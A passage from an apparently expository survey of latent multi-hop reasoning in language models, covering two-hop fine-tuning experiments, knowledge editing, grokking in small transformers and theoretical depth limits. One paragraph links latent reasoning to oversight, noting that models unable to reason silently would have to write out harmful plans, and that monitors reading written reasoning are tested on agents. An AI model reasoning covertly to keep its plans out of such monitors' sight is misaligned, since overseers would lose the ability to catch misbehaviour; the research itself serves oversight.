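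The format of the question also matters. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron scored 100% on two-hop chains but between 9% and 40% on the random network, although both tests put all the facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu gave no worked examples, which may have made his task harder to recognise. But accuracy stayed near chance when he tried other wordings, other ways of answering, and facts such as cities and colleges. His prompts give the birth years first, which should have made the task easier, because a model could look up the shared year as soon as it reads who was born in the same year as whom.

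The most likely explanation is that the successful models had more training on tasks of this kind. Developers train models like Opus 4.5 extensively after pretraining, while Allen-Zhu deliberately tested his before any such training. He doubts that later training can easily add a missing skill, and recommends including two-hop examples well before a model has seen a trillion tokens. The fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B is evidence against that view, but only for a narrow version of the skill, because Guo and colleagues built their prompts from six sentence patterns. Running ImplicitHop on the same 8-billion-parameter model before and after its later training would measure that training's contribution more directly.

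## Teaching an existing model new facts and asking it to combine them

When the facts are in the prompt, a model can combine them without recalling anything. To test recall as well and still rule out memorised links, researchers can fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further) on synthetic facts, then ask about them without including them in the prompt. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans published the best-known experiment of this kind in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. The November 2025 revision is titled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

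### Two invented facts

Each chain linked a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. A model that has learned both facts should be able to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, with the two facts of each chain in separate training documents. They wrote every fact in 30 different ways so that the models would not just memorize one sentence. For some chains, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning. They then tested the models on the remaining chains.

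The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct city, since a model might make some progress without getting the answer right. The models gave the correct city no more probability than they gave a city picked at random from the other questions.

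Changing the training mix did not help. Llama 3 8B stayed at chance whether it trained on the single facts alone, on facts and immediate answers, or on both plus examples of written reasoning. Leaving out the examples of written reasoning only made it worse at answering with written reasoning.

### Attempts to repair the failure from inside

The model may store the facts in the wrong order, with Hay's birthplace in earlier layers than Russ's marriage. If this were the only problem and facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%.

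Balesni and colleagues tested this by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions, and ran the whole sequence twice to limit forgetting. The model still could not combine the facts without writing out its reasoning.

They also tried to train the model to find the bridge entity. They added a penalty if its internal state at layer 10, at the end of a description such as "Russ's spouse", did not match Hay. One version required the state to predict the word "Hay" as output, and another required it to resemble the vector that represents "Hay" as input. Llama learned to match the bridge entity on the training questions, but on new questions it did hardly better than chance. It had apparently memorised a bridge for each training question without learning how to find one. The penalty also covered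 only the first lookup, so it did not train the model to use Hay for the second.

### Conditions in which models succeed

The outcome changes when the two facts appear together, or when one of them is natural.

| Source of the two facts | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Two synthetic facts, separate training documents | Chance |
| Two synthetic facts, same training document | Above chance |
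| Two synthetic facts, both in the prompt | Above chance |
| A synthetic fact leading to a natural one | About 20% on average, with large differences between categories |

Success with facts from the same document is the hardest result to interpret. A model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together may learn to associate Russ directly with Showing. Balesni and colleagues therefore put other chains into the same documents. Llama's accuracy fell to about 5% with three extra chains, still above chance, and to chance with ten. Even with ten, the model gave the right city slightly more probability than a random one.

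In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that association could also explain these results, and one of the researchers agreed. The reader then repeated the test with three extra chains and got about 25% accuracy in one run, which he took as a sign of real composition. But a document with four chains names four cities, so a model that remembered the document and picked one of its cities at random would also be right 25% of the time.

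The condition with one natural fact gives better evidence. The researchers linked invented people to real things, such as a workplace or a favourite thing, and asked about a property of the real thing, such as the city it is in. No text can connect the invented person with that city, and the two facts never appear together. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) reports the same ability. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", models answer "Japanese" when asked what language people speak in John Doe's city.

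This ability is weak, though. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Zhiyun Shi repeated the test with 1,380 questions in 18 sets. Llama 3 8B got 17% right, up from 8% before it had learned anything about the invented people. It got 67% right when the question named the real thing directly. If the 8% reflects guessing, the model combined the facts in roughly (17 − 8) / (67 − 8), or 15%, of the cases where it could have.

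### Why the title changed

The first version of the paper suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in current models. That would help oversight, because a model would have to write down a harmful plan to work it out. Balesni and colleagues also tested released models on Biran and colleagues' questions about real people and works, and many of those models scored zero in most categories without written reasoning.

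The revised version still reports that models fail to combine two synthetic facts, but it concludes that they are clearly capable of latent two-hop reasoning, since they can combine a synthetic fact with a natural one. It warns that tests can overstate this ability, because success on natural facts may come from shortcuts, or understate it, because failure on synthetic facts may come from a training set-up unlike that of frontier models. For questions about oversight, it now recommends giving AI agents complete tasks and checking whether a monitor that reads their written reasoning catches misbehaviour.

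They suspect that the failure comes from a mismatch between two roles of the bridge entity. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, but the model must use Hay as an input to look up Hay's birthplace. An internal state that suits one role may not suit the other. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back as an ordinary word.

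This doesn't explain why natural facts are easier. One of the researchers said they had no good explanation, but suggested that an entity may need to appear in many facts before a model can use it to combine them. In their data, each bridge entity appeared in only two facts.

### Practice as a second hop

Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in an eight-layer network they trained from scratch, so they could control how each fact appeared in training. The network learned 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. Of these facts, 5% appeared only on their own, while the other 95% also appeared in 273,600 two-hop training questions.

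| First fact | Second fact | New two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in two-hop questions | Practised in two-hop questions | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only on its own | Practised in two-hop questions | Improved later in training |
| Practised in two-hop questions | Seen only on its own | Near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance |

The network found the bridge entity by layer 5 in all these cases, so it failed at the second lookup. When it answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into the right output word. Zhang and colleagues could predict almost everything the upper layers did in this case with a simple linear formula. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation to find a new entity. Training had never required them to do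 this with facts that appeared only on their own.

To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained just the upper layers on those facts, using internal states instead of words as input. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although this extra training included no two-hop questions. A looped version of the network, which ran the same four layers twice, did better still, answering 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact lacked practice and 84% when both did. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, it scored 79% and 66% under the same two conditions.

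These results match what Balesni and colleagues found. Neither synthetic fact in their test chains had appeared in a two-hop question during training. When the second fact was natural, it had probably served as a second hop somewhere in pretraining. But the studies disagree about the first fact. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* found that it needed practice too, and one of its researchers noted in the online discussion that the success with one natural fact does not fit this finding.

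### Knowledge editing as a second test

Knowledge editing, which changes one stored fact in a model's weights, is another way to test whether a model combines facts. Earlier tests of editing mainly checked whether the model recalled the new fact and kept unrelated ones. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added multi-hop questions. For example, if an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer to who is married to the prime minister.

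The collection has 9,218 sets of questions with invented changes and 1,868 with real changes that happened between April 2021 and April 2023. Each set concerns a chain of two to four facts, and Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall. They then edited one to four facts per chain with four methods. Plain fine-tuning trains on the new fact, MEND uses a second network to work out the changes to the weights, and ROME and MEMIT rewrite MLP layers where the model seems to store the fact. These are the results for GPT-J on 3,000 chains with invented changes:

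| Method | New facts recalled | Multi-hop, immediate answer | Multi-hop, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After the MEMIT edits, GPT-J could recall every fact needed for 91.3% of the chains, but it answered only 7.0% of all chains correctly. Its compositionality gap was therefore at least 92%, compared with about 60% before the edits. The marking was generous because a chain counted as correct if the model correctly answered any one of three wordings of the question.

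Written reasoning helped surprisingly little, given how well it worked for Balesni and colleagues' models. One likely reason is that the editing methods taught each fact as a single statement to complete, while Balesni and colleagues used 30 wordings and included examples of written reasoning. An edited model may complete that statement correctly but still write the old fact when its reasoning uses a different wording. Results were better on questions about some real changes, where GPT-J edited with MEND answered 16.0% correctly when answering immediately and 38.2% with written reasoning.

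Zhong and colleagues concluded that such methods hard-code a new fact without integrating it with the others. They instead left the weights alone and kept the changes in an external list. The model split each question into steps and checked every intermediate answer against the list. With this method, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions with invented changes when the list held the changes for one chain at a time, but only 14.2% when it held the changes for all 3,000.

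### Making the bridge readable

Shi notes in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that multi-hop editing tests mix two kinds of question. Suppose an edit makes an invented person, Lena Hart, a citizen of Japan. If a question ends in her citizenship, the answer is "Japan", the word the model was trained to produce. If it asks for the head of state of her country, Japan is only the bridge entity, and the answer appears nowhere in the edit. In a standard set of 300 two-hop test cases from MQuAKE, 241 ended in the edited fact, and plain fine-tuning got 81% to 89% of such cases right. Shi therefore also scored 213 questions in which the edited fact came first and the model had to supply the second fact from memory.

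On those questions, fine-tuned models often gave the answer that was correct before the edit. For example, when the edit changed gelato's origin to Portugal, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. In other cases, it answered with the bridge entity instead of the final answer.

To check which entity the second lookup received, Shi recorded the original model's internal state after it read the new entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and compared it with the state at the end of the bridge description in the two-hop question. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B, the state in the two-hop question resembled the new entity more than the old one in 23% of the questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model could produce the new fact as an answer, but its state usually still represented the old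 entity at the point where the second lookup needed the new one.

Replacing that state shows that this is a cause of the failure. When Shi put the original model's state for the new entity into Qwen2.5 models edited by several methods, their accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second lookup therefore still worked when it received the right entity. Inserting an entity in the late layers did not help.

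Shi's training method, called LEGIBLE, aims for the same effect without any intervention when the model answers. It adds two terms to the ordinary training loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = ordinary loss + 3 × (bridge error + drift)

bridge error = ‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²

Here *h* is the state of the model being trained at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and *e* is the original model's state for "Japan" in the neutral sentence. Both come from the layer by which the second lookup has finished using the bridge (layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B). The drift term penalises changes to the state for the same kind of phrase about three other people, so that the model doesn't learn that they are Japanese too. The training includes no multi-hop questions.

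The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions. CaKE is an editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model.

| Model | Original facts, no edit | Plain fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 38% | 42% | 78% |

Models thus combined the newly written facts more often than they had combined their original ones. On Balesni and colleagues' test with one natural fact, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%. The two penalties that Balesni and colleagues had tried gave scores between 16% and 22%.

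All three methods train the bridge's internal state, so the difference must come from what they train it to resemble. Shi tested this by changing only the target in LEGIBLE. Training the state towards the output vector for the new entity's name gave 22% to 23%, and training it towards the input vector gave 25% to 27%. Neither was better than plain fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues were probably right that the bridge has the wrong form, but their penalties trained it towards other forms that the second lookup could not use.

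A fact added with AlphaEdit, a different editing method, may be usable in one position but not in another. AlphaEdit writes the new fact into early layers, where the model processes the subject's name. Depending on the model, edited models answered 30% to 58% of two-hop questions correctly when the edit changed the first fact, but only 6% to 12% when it changed the second. In the second case, the question never names the subject of the edited fact, so the early layers never process that name. Feng and colleagues also found that models can learn facts in early or late layers, and that the two support different kinds of inference.

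LEGIBLE's scores come from lenient marking, which counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in a short output, in either of two question formats. Under stricter marking, Qwen2.5 7B's score with LEGIBLE falls from 71% to 50%, though its scores also fall with plain fine-tuning (from 30% to 15%) and on the original facts (from 54% to 35%). LEGIBLE also damages other knowledge. After an edit, Qwen2.5 7B still correctly gave 66% of the similar facts it had known about other subjects, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning and 98% after AlphaEdit. The method needs a bridge entity that the model already knows, because its target is the state the model forms when it reads that entity's name. It therefore offers no obvious remedy for chains like Russ → Hay → Showing, where the bridge is invented too.

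### Do fine-tuned facts behave like pretrained ones?

Models' failure to combine two synthetic facts cannot be a general limit on latent composition, since frontier models answer many two-hop questions about natural facts that are very unlikely to have shortcuts. Fine-tuning exposes a model to a fact much less than pretraining does. Hay appeared as someone's spouse and as someone with a birthplace, and rewording a sentence thirty times doesn't add other contexts. In pretraining, a model reads about Japan in thousands of different contexts, often in texts that go from a person or a company to the country and then to something else about it.

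But learning facts in pretraining does not ensure that a model can combine them either. Karmim and colleagues pretrained models on facts about invented people. For people who never appeared in pretraining text that combined facts, the models answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Models with 124 million to 774 million parameters did equally badly, though all are tiny by current standards.

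Natural facts also differ from one another. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert ones, which a model can recall but not use in this way. One test measures whether a model that has learned to link Paris to "crab" also links Munich to "crab". A fact was more likely to support such inferences if it could be computed from the model's internal state with a simple linear formula before fine-tuning, and this predicted success better than whether the model could recall the fact. These inferences are statistical guesses, not two-hop chains, so the results are only loosely comparable to those on two-hop questions.

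In a closer parallel, Shi retrained Qwen2.5 7B on natural facts it already knew, which made them easier to combine. When he rewrote all 213 facts in one model, accuracy rose from 75% to 81%, compared with 89% when he rewrote them one at a time.

How a model learned and represented a fact seems to matter most, and fine-tuning on a few sentences is a particularly poor way to make a fact usable. Experiments with fine-tuned facts are therefore weak evidence of the most a frontier model can do with familiar knowledge. They are better evidence of what happens when a developer corrects a model after training, or when a model has read about something only a few times. Such a model may answer a direct question correctly and still give outdated answers to questions that depend on the same fact.

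## Training small models from scratch on invented facts

In fine-tuning experiments, researchers control a few new facts but don't know what else the model was trained on. When they train a small network from scratch on an invented world, they write all of its training data, so they know which facts appeared only in isolation and which also appeared in examples that combine facts.

### New combinations and unused facts

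Suppose a network has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. (The experiments use invented names or arbitrary symbols.) Asking it when Barack's wife was born can test two different abilities, depending on what else was in the training data:

- **New combination:** Training included other two-hop examples that rely on these facts, such as "Barack's wife is from Chicago" and "Malia's mother was born in 1964". The network has practised with both facts, but never with the two together.
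- **Unused facts:** Training presented both facts only on their own, and no two-hop example relied on either.

Zhang and Chen divide their invented world into two halves. Their networks learn the single facts of both halves, plus 10,000 of the 50,000 two-hop chains in one half and none in the other. If a network can answer the remaining chains in the first half, it has learned more than a list of answers. Only success in the second half, where no fact was used in a training chain, shows that it can combine any facts it knows.

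### Learning to compose long after memorising

Most of these experiments follow a design by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented a world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop examples. In one run, an eight-layer network trained on all 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-hop examples, or 7.2 for each fact in the other 95%.

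After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it on the same data, and its accuracy on new combinations rose to almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. On questions about unused facts, the network still scored zero after 2 million steps.

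The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished memorising the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no real difference, and larger networks needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

Wang and colleagues explain this by how much the network has to store. Memorising everything in the run above requires storing about 314,000 items (40,000 facts and 274,000 two-hop answers), while combining facts requires at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Adding two-hop examples increases the storage needed for memorising much faster than the storage needed for combining. Training also included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that store less. Stronger weight decay made the improvement come sooner, as expected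 under this explanation.

### Why the second fact needs practice

To find out how the trained network combined facts, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of its internal state with the state from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. The network worked in two stages:

1. Up to layer 5, it looks up the first fact and holds the bridge entity at the position of the first relation ("wife"). The second relation ("born in") stays at its own position.
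2. Above layer 5, it combines the bridge entity with the second relation and looks up the answer.

When the network had only memorised its examples, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5, but changing it had little effect on the answer. The long training therefore seems to have mainly built the second stage.

This also explains the failure with unused facts. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact they look up, and training pushes them to store one only if the fact comes second in some two-hop example. When Wang and colleagues asked about unused facts, the bridge entity and the second relation both reached layer 5 as usual, but the upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

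Their test left both facts unused, so it could not show whether a network also needs practice using the first fact. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, varied the two facts separately and found that it does not. With enough training, their network could use an otherwise unused fact as the first hop, as Zhang and colleagues' network later did. They then removed certain facts from the second position in all two-hop training examples but kept them in the first. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts second and did as well as before on other questions. The more often a fact came second in training, the earlier the network learned to answer new questions that ended with it.

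Ye and colleagues also trained a network only on two-hop examples, without the individual facts behind them. It took longer but still learned to answer new combinations, so a network can evidently work out those facts from their combinations.

Comparisons do not need a second copy of each fact, because the network can look up both values in the same layers. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 entities, each with 20 attributes such as age. After long training, the network correctly compared entities whose values it had seen only as single facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks were much worse at comparing majors, but they also had to look up each major's rank.

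In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out some entities' values and provided only comparisons with other entities. The network answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly and could also give most of the missing values. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then leading models, scored at most 37.3% with the facts in the prompt, and guessing would score 33.3%.

### How much data and depth longer chains need

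In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yuekun Yao and colleagues extended the design to three and four hops. Their smaller world had 250 people and 10 relations, such as "instructor" and "mentor", and the larger had 500 people and 20 relations. They trained a 12-layer network on a profile of each person, which listed all the single facts, and on a random sample of questions that combined these facts. The table shows the smallest samples that let the network answer more than 80% of new questions correctly.

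| Hops | Smaller world | Larger world |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 of 5,000 possible questions | 20,000 of 40,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 of 50,000 | 200,000 of 800,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 of 500,000 | 2,000,000 of 16,000,000 |

In the larger world, each extra hop required ten times as many examples. The network's accuracy on new four-hop questions rose sharply from 6.3% with 1 million training examples to 100% with 2 million. The exact growth rate is uncertain because Yao and colleagues tested only three chain lengths and a few sample sizes, with a single sample size for two hops.

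As chains got longer, the network needed a smaller share of the possible questions (a half, a quarter and an eighth in the larger world), but it needed more examples overall because the number of possible questions grew faster than the share fell. When Yao and colleagues used the same first two relations in every four-hop question, 20,000 examples were enough. The number of training examples needed therefore depends mainly on the variety of relation combinations, rather than on the number of facts in each chain.

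Larger networks, with up to about 770 million parameters, needed as many examples as the small one. Starting from pretrained GPT-2 didn't help either.

A curriculum did help. The network trained on two-hop questions first, then on two-hop and three-hop questions, and finally on all three lengths. In the larger world, it then needed only 100,000 four-hop examples, plus 132,000 shorter ones, instead of 2 million. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start did not reduce the 2 million, so the benefit came from the order. Yao and colleagues found that a network trained in stages first learns the early lookups and then adds later ones to them. Even with the curriculum, the number of examples needed grew with the number of hops.

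They also varied the number of layers, using the smaller world and the sample sizes in the table:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The network needed three layers to pass 90% on two-hop questions, four layers on three-hop questions and five layers on four-hop questions. This agrees with their proof that, under an assumption about attention, the required depth grows in proportion to the number of hops.

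All these tests used new combinations of facts. Because Yao and colleagues sampled the training questions at random, nearly every fact in a test question had already appeared in other composed questions during training. Their results measure how much of this training a network needs to combine such facts. They don't measure whether it can combine facts that never appeared in a composed training question.

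### Invented people who never appear in composed text

Karmim and colleagues tested unused facts in ordinary English by writing biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, a friend and an enemy. They split the people into two halves, and each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own half. All the biographies went into pretraining, but only one half of the people also appeared in composed text, which made up 70% of most training mixes. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on questions about three quarters of that half, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the other half.

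The table shows two-hop accuracy for a network of GPT-2's smallest size.

| Composed text in pretraining | People in that text | People never in it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Friend named: "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" | 2% | 2% |
| Friend not named: "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" | 54% | 1% |
| Friend not named, written as database entries | 71% | 1% |
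| Sentences and database entries, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

Naming the friend probably made the composed text useless as practice, because the network could recall Ashford directly from "Delia Crane". Forgotten facts don't explain the 1% in the last row, since the network still answered 82% of single-fact questions about those people. A network with Llama's design gave similar results. No network could answer three-hop questions, even about people in the composed text.

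The 76% may overstate how well the network combined facts. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but the pretraining text contained composed statements about the same people, so the network may have remembered some of the answers. A network that combined facts should do better when it knows both single facts, but this one got only 60% of the two-hop questions right in those cases, below its overall score of 76%. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

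They conclude that models seem to need exposure to composed contexts in pretraining for latent composition. The 1% result for everyone else supports this for the eight mixes of composed text they tried, but other changes to the training data have made unused facts easier to combine.

### Identity examples and placeholders

*Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) makes the simplest such change. It trains networks on single facts, with no two-hop examples, and adds examples in which the network receives a bridge entity and has to return it unchanged, such as Michelle → Michelle. Networks trained without these identity examples failed at two-hop questions. A standard GPT-2 trained with them did well when each starting entity could lead to only one final answer, but its accuracy fell as the number of possible answers per starting entity rose.

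Lin and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified network that amounts to a table of scores, with a row for each input word and a column for each output word. To answer a question, the network adds up the rows of its words and picks the column with the highest total. Take the question of when Barack's wife was born:

1. The identity example gives Michelle's row a high score for "Michelle", and the fact about her birth gives it a high score for "1964".
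2. The fact about Barack's marriage gives Barack's row a high score for "Michelle".
3. Training tends to settle on tables whose rows share patterns, so Barack's row also picks up a higher score for "1964".
4. The words "born in" lower the scores of all people and raise those of years, which leaves 1964 on top.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, this network answers every two-hop question correctly if trained with identity examples and none if trained without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result for another simplified network. Neither proof means that identity examples are always necessary, since Wang and colleagues' networks learned new combinations from two-hop examples without them.

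The simplified network links Barack directly to 1964, which researchers in this field would call a shortcut. The link is enough if Barack has only one possible answer, but with four the network would be right only about a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues started a GPT-2 network with smaller random weights and got better results than such a link would give. As the network trained, its internal state for descriptions like "Barack's wife" came to resemble its state for the bridge entity, which suggests that it was finding the bridge.

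*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* reports that identity examples produced no composition in a harder world, where 400 two-hop chains start from each entity. The researchers did get composition by presenting each individual fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved its relation to where the second relation appears in a two-hop question. They also kept the two-hop examples for 95% of the facts. After long training, the network answered two-hop questions about the remaining 5% essentially perfectly, although no two-hop example had used those facts.

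The network failed when only the unused facts appeared in the new format, and also when the researchers removed all two-hop examples. When only some of the unused facts appeared in the new format, it composed only some of the chains. The network apparently has to learn the second lookup from two-hop examples and connect it to the new format through facts that appear in both the examples and that format. A looped network can also combine unused facts without any change to the training data.

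### What carries over to large models

Practice with the second fact probably matters in much larger models too, because that would explain when Balesni and colleagues' models could combine facts and when they could not.

Identity examples are less likely to matter for large models, which have already had plenty of similar practice. Lin and colleagues found that OLMo 2 could reliably repeat a bridge entity when asked, which they take as a sign that pretraining supplies an identity bridge. But copying a word from the prompt does not show that a model can use that entity internally to look up another fact. Llama 3 8B can presumably repeat "Hay", yet it could not name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

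The numbers of training steps and layers don't carry over to larger models. Wang and colleagues' network went through its training data more than 1,100 times before it composed facts reliably, far more often than developers usually repeat pretraining text. Larger models may not need so much repetition if their text contains enough composed statements, but nobody knows the ratio of composed to single facts in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues' network also took longer to learn when each name had two tokens and shared them with other names, as real names do.

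Similarly, Yao and colleagues' five-layer network could answer four-hop questions about a smaller set of invented facts, while frontier models with far more layers mostly fail on four-hop questions. The small network had only 2,500 facts to store and nothing else to learn. In larger models, Hochman and colleagues found that recalling even one fact takes several layers.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for those failures. Their 12-layer network had more than enough layers for four hops, but it got almost every question wrong after training on a million examples. Ordinary text probably contains far fewer statements that combine four facts than statements that combine two. A frontier model that scores near chance on four-hop questions may therefore have enough layers but too few training examples of this kind.

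## What theory says about depth and composition

Training experiments show which ways of combining facts a network learns. Theorists ask what a transformer with a given number of layers could compute with the best possible weights. If no weights can solve a task, no training method will succeed, but even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

### The problem in formal terms

A two-hop question composes two functions. Let *g* take each person to a country of birth, and let *f* take each country to its calling code. Given a table for *g*, a table for *f* and a person *x*, the task is to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)). If *x* is Frida Kahlo, *g*(*x*) is Mexico and *f*(Mexico) is 52. The *k*-step version has *k* tables and asks for

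*f*ₖ(… *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)) …)

In most of the proofs, the tables appear in the prompt, with one short statement per entry, so the proofs concern in-context facts. Each table has *n* entries.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions once the functions' tables are large enough. They compare the layer to a game with three players, Faye, Grace and Xavier. Faye knows *f*, Grace knows *g*, and all three know *x*. Faye and Grace can each send a message to Xavier, but not to each other, and Xavier must then compute *f*(*g*(*x*)).

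Grace only has to send *g*(*x*). Faye doesn't know *g*(*x*), so she can't tell which entry of her table Xavier needs, and has to describe the whole table. Suppose there are four countries, and each can have any of four codes. That allows 4⁴ = 256 tables, which takes 8 bits to describe. If Faye may send only 7 bits, she has 128 possible messages, so some tables must share a message. These two might:

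| Country | One table | Another table |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 52 | 52 |
| Japan | 81 | 81 |
| Spain | 34 | 34 |
| Peru | 51 | 34 |

If *x* was born in Peru, Xavier receives the same messages in both cases and must be wrong in one. With *n* entries there are *n*ⁿ possible tables, so Faye needs *n* log₂ *n* bits to distinguish them.

An attention layer has the same difficulty. At the token that names *x*, each attention head (one of several units that work side by side in a layer) takes a weighted average over all the tokens. The weight of a token depends only on that token and on *x*, because the layer has not found *g*(*x*) yet. The average can be split by where the tokens come from:

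output = (*F* + *G* + *X*) / (*F*′ + *G*′ + *X*′)

*F* is the weighted sum over the tokens of *f*'s table, and *F*′ is the sum of their weights. The other terms are the same sums for *g*'s table and the question. *F* and *F*′ therefore contain all the information the head gets about *f*. If *F* is a list of *d* numbers and each number has *p* bits, *F* and *F*′ together hold (*d* + 1)*p* bits for one head, or *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits for *H* heads. If *H*(*d* + 1)*p* is less than *n* log₂ *n*, the layer must get some questions wrong.

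Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer with 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, one layer can pass on 66,048 bits, enough for a table of about 5,300 entries. For a random table of 10,000 entries, Peng and colleagues' formula gives a minimum error rate of 17%. This minimum never exceeds a third, however large the table. Real tables can be easier than random ones because regular patterns reduce the number of bits needed to describe them. For example, a table in which every country had the same code would need very few.

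This result assumes no unproved hypothesis, but it applies to tables much larger than those in the tests that models fail. ImplicitHop's longest prompts held about 100 facts. Peng and colleagues also report anecdotal evidence of language models giving wrong answers on small tables. They argue that the bound overstates what the layer can do, because a weighted average is a poor way to encode a table.

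The proof would work almost as well without *g*. Peng and colleagues point out that it also rules out a single lookup if the prompt lists many birthplaces, ends with "where was Einstein born?" and requires the answer at the last token. The lookup fails because that token doesn't yet hold "Einstein" when the layer runs. A second layer solves the problem, because the first can fetch the name and the second can look up the birthplace. Guo and colleagues' three-layer network composes two facts in the same way.

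*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the communication argument to *L* layers by giving the players *L* rounds of messages. It proves, again without relying on an unproved hypothesis, that *L* layers cannot perform a certain *L*-step composition unless the network's width grows as a power of the prompt's length, though other chains of the same length need far fewer layers.

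### Eight hops in three rounds

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study a task in which a network repeatedly looks back through a string of letters. Each hop goes to the previous occurrence of the current letter, then moves to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to "b", and that "b" leads to "c".

Following such links one at a time would take *k* rounds for *k* hops. A transformer can do better because every position works at the same time. Suppose A links to B, B to C and so on up to I, which is eight hops from A. In each round, every position looks at the position it currently points to and copies that position's pointer:

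| Position | Points to at first | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | E | I |
| C | D | E | G | – |
| E | F | G | I | – |

After round 1, A points two steps ahead to C, and C points two steps ahead to E. In round 2, A copies C's pointer and now points four steps ahead, to E. In round 3, it copies E's pointer and reaches I, eight steps ahead, because each round doubles the distance.

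Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with one head per layer can follow *k* hops in ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. One hop takes two layers and each doubling of *k* adds one more, so eight hops take five. They also prove that the depth must grow at least in proportion to log *k*. Unlike the first result, this one relies on an unproved hypothesis, and it covers only networks of limited width and chains whose length grows as a power of the prompt's length.

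Networks can learn the doubling method through training. Sanford and colleagues trained networks of two to six layers to make up to 16 hops through 100-letter strings from a four-letter alphabet. Four layers were enough for four hops, five for eight and six for 16. The trained networks' attention patterns resembled the intermediate pointers in the proof.

### Why doubling does not carry over to stored facts

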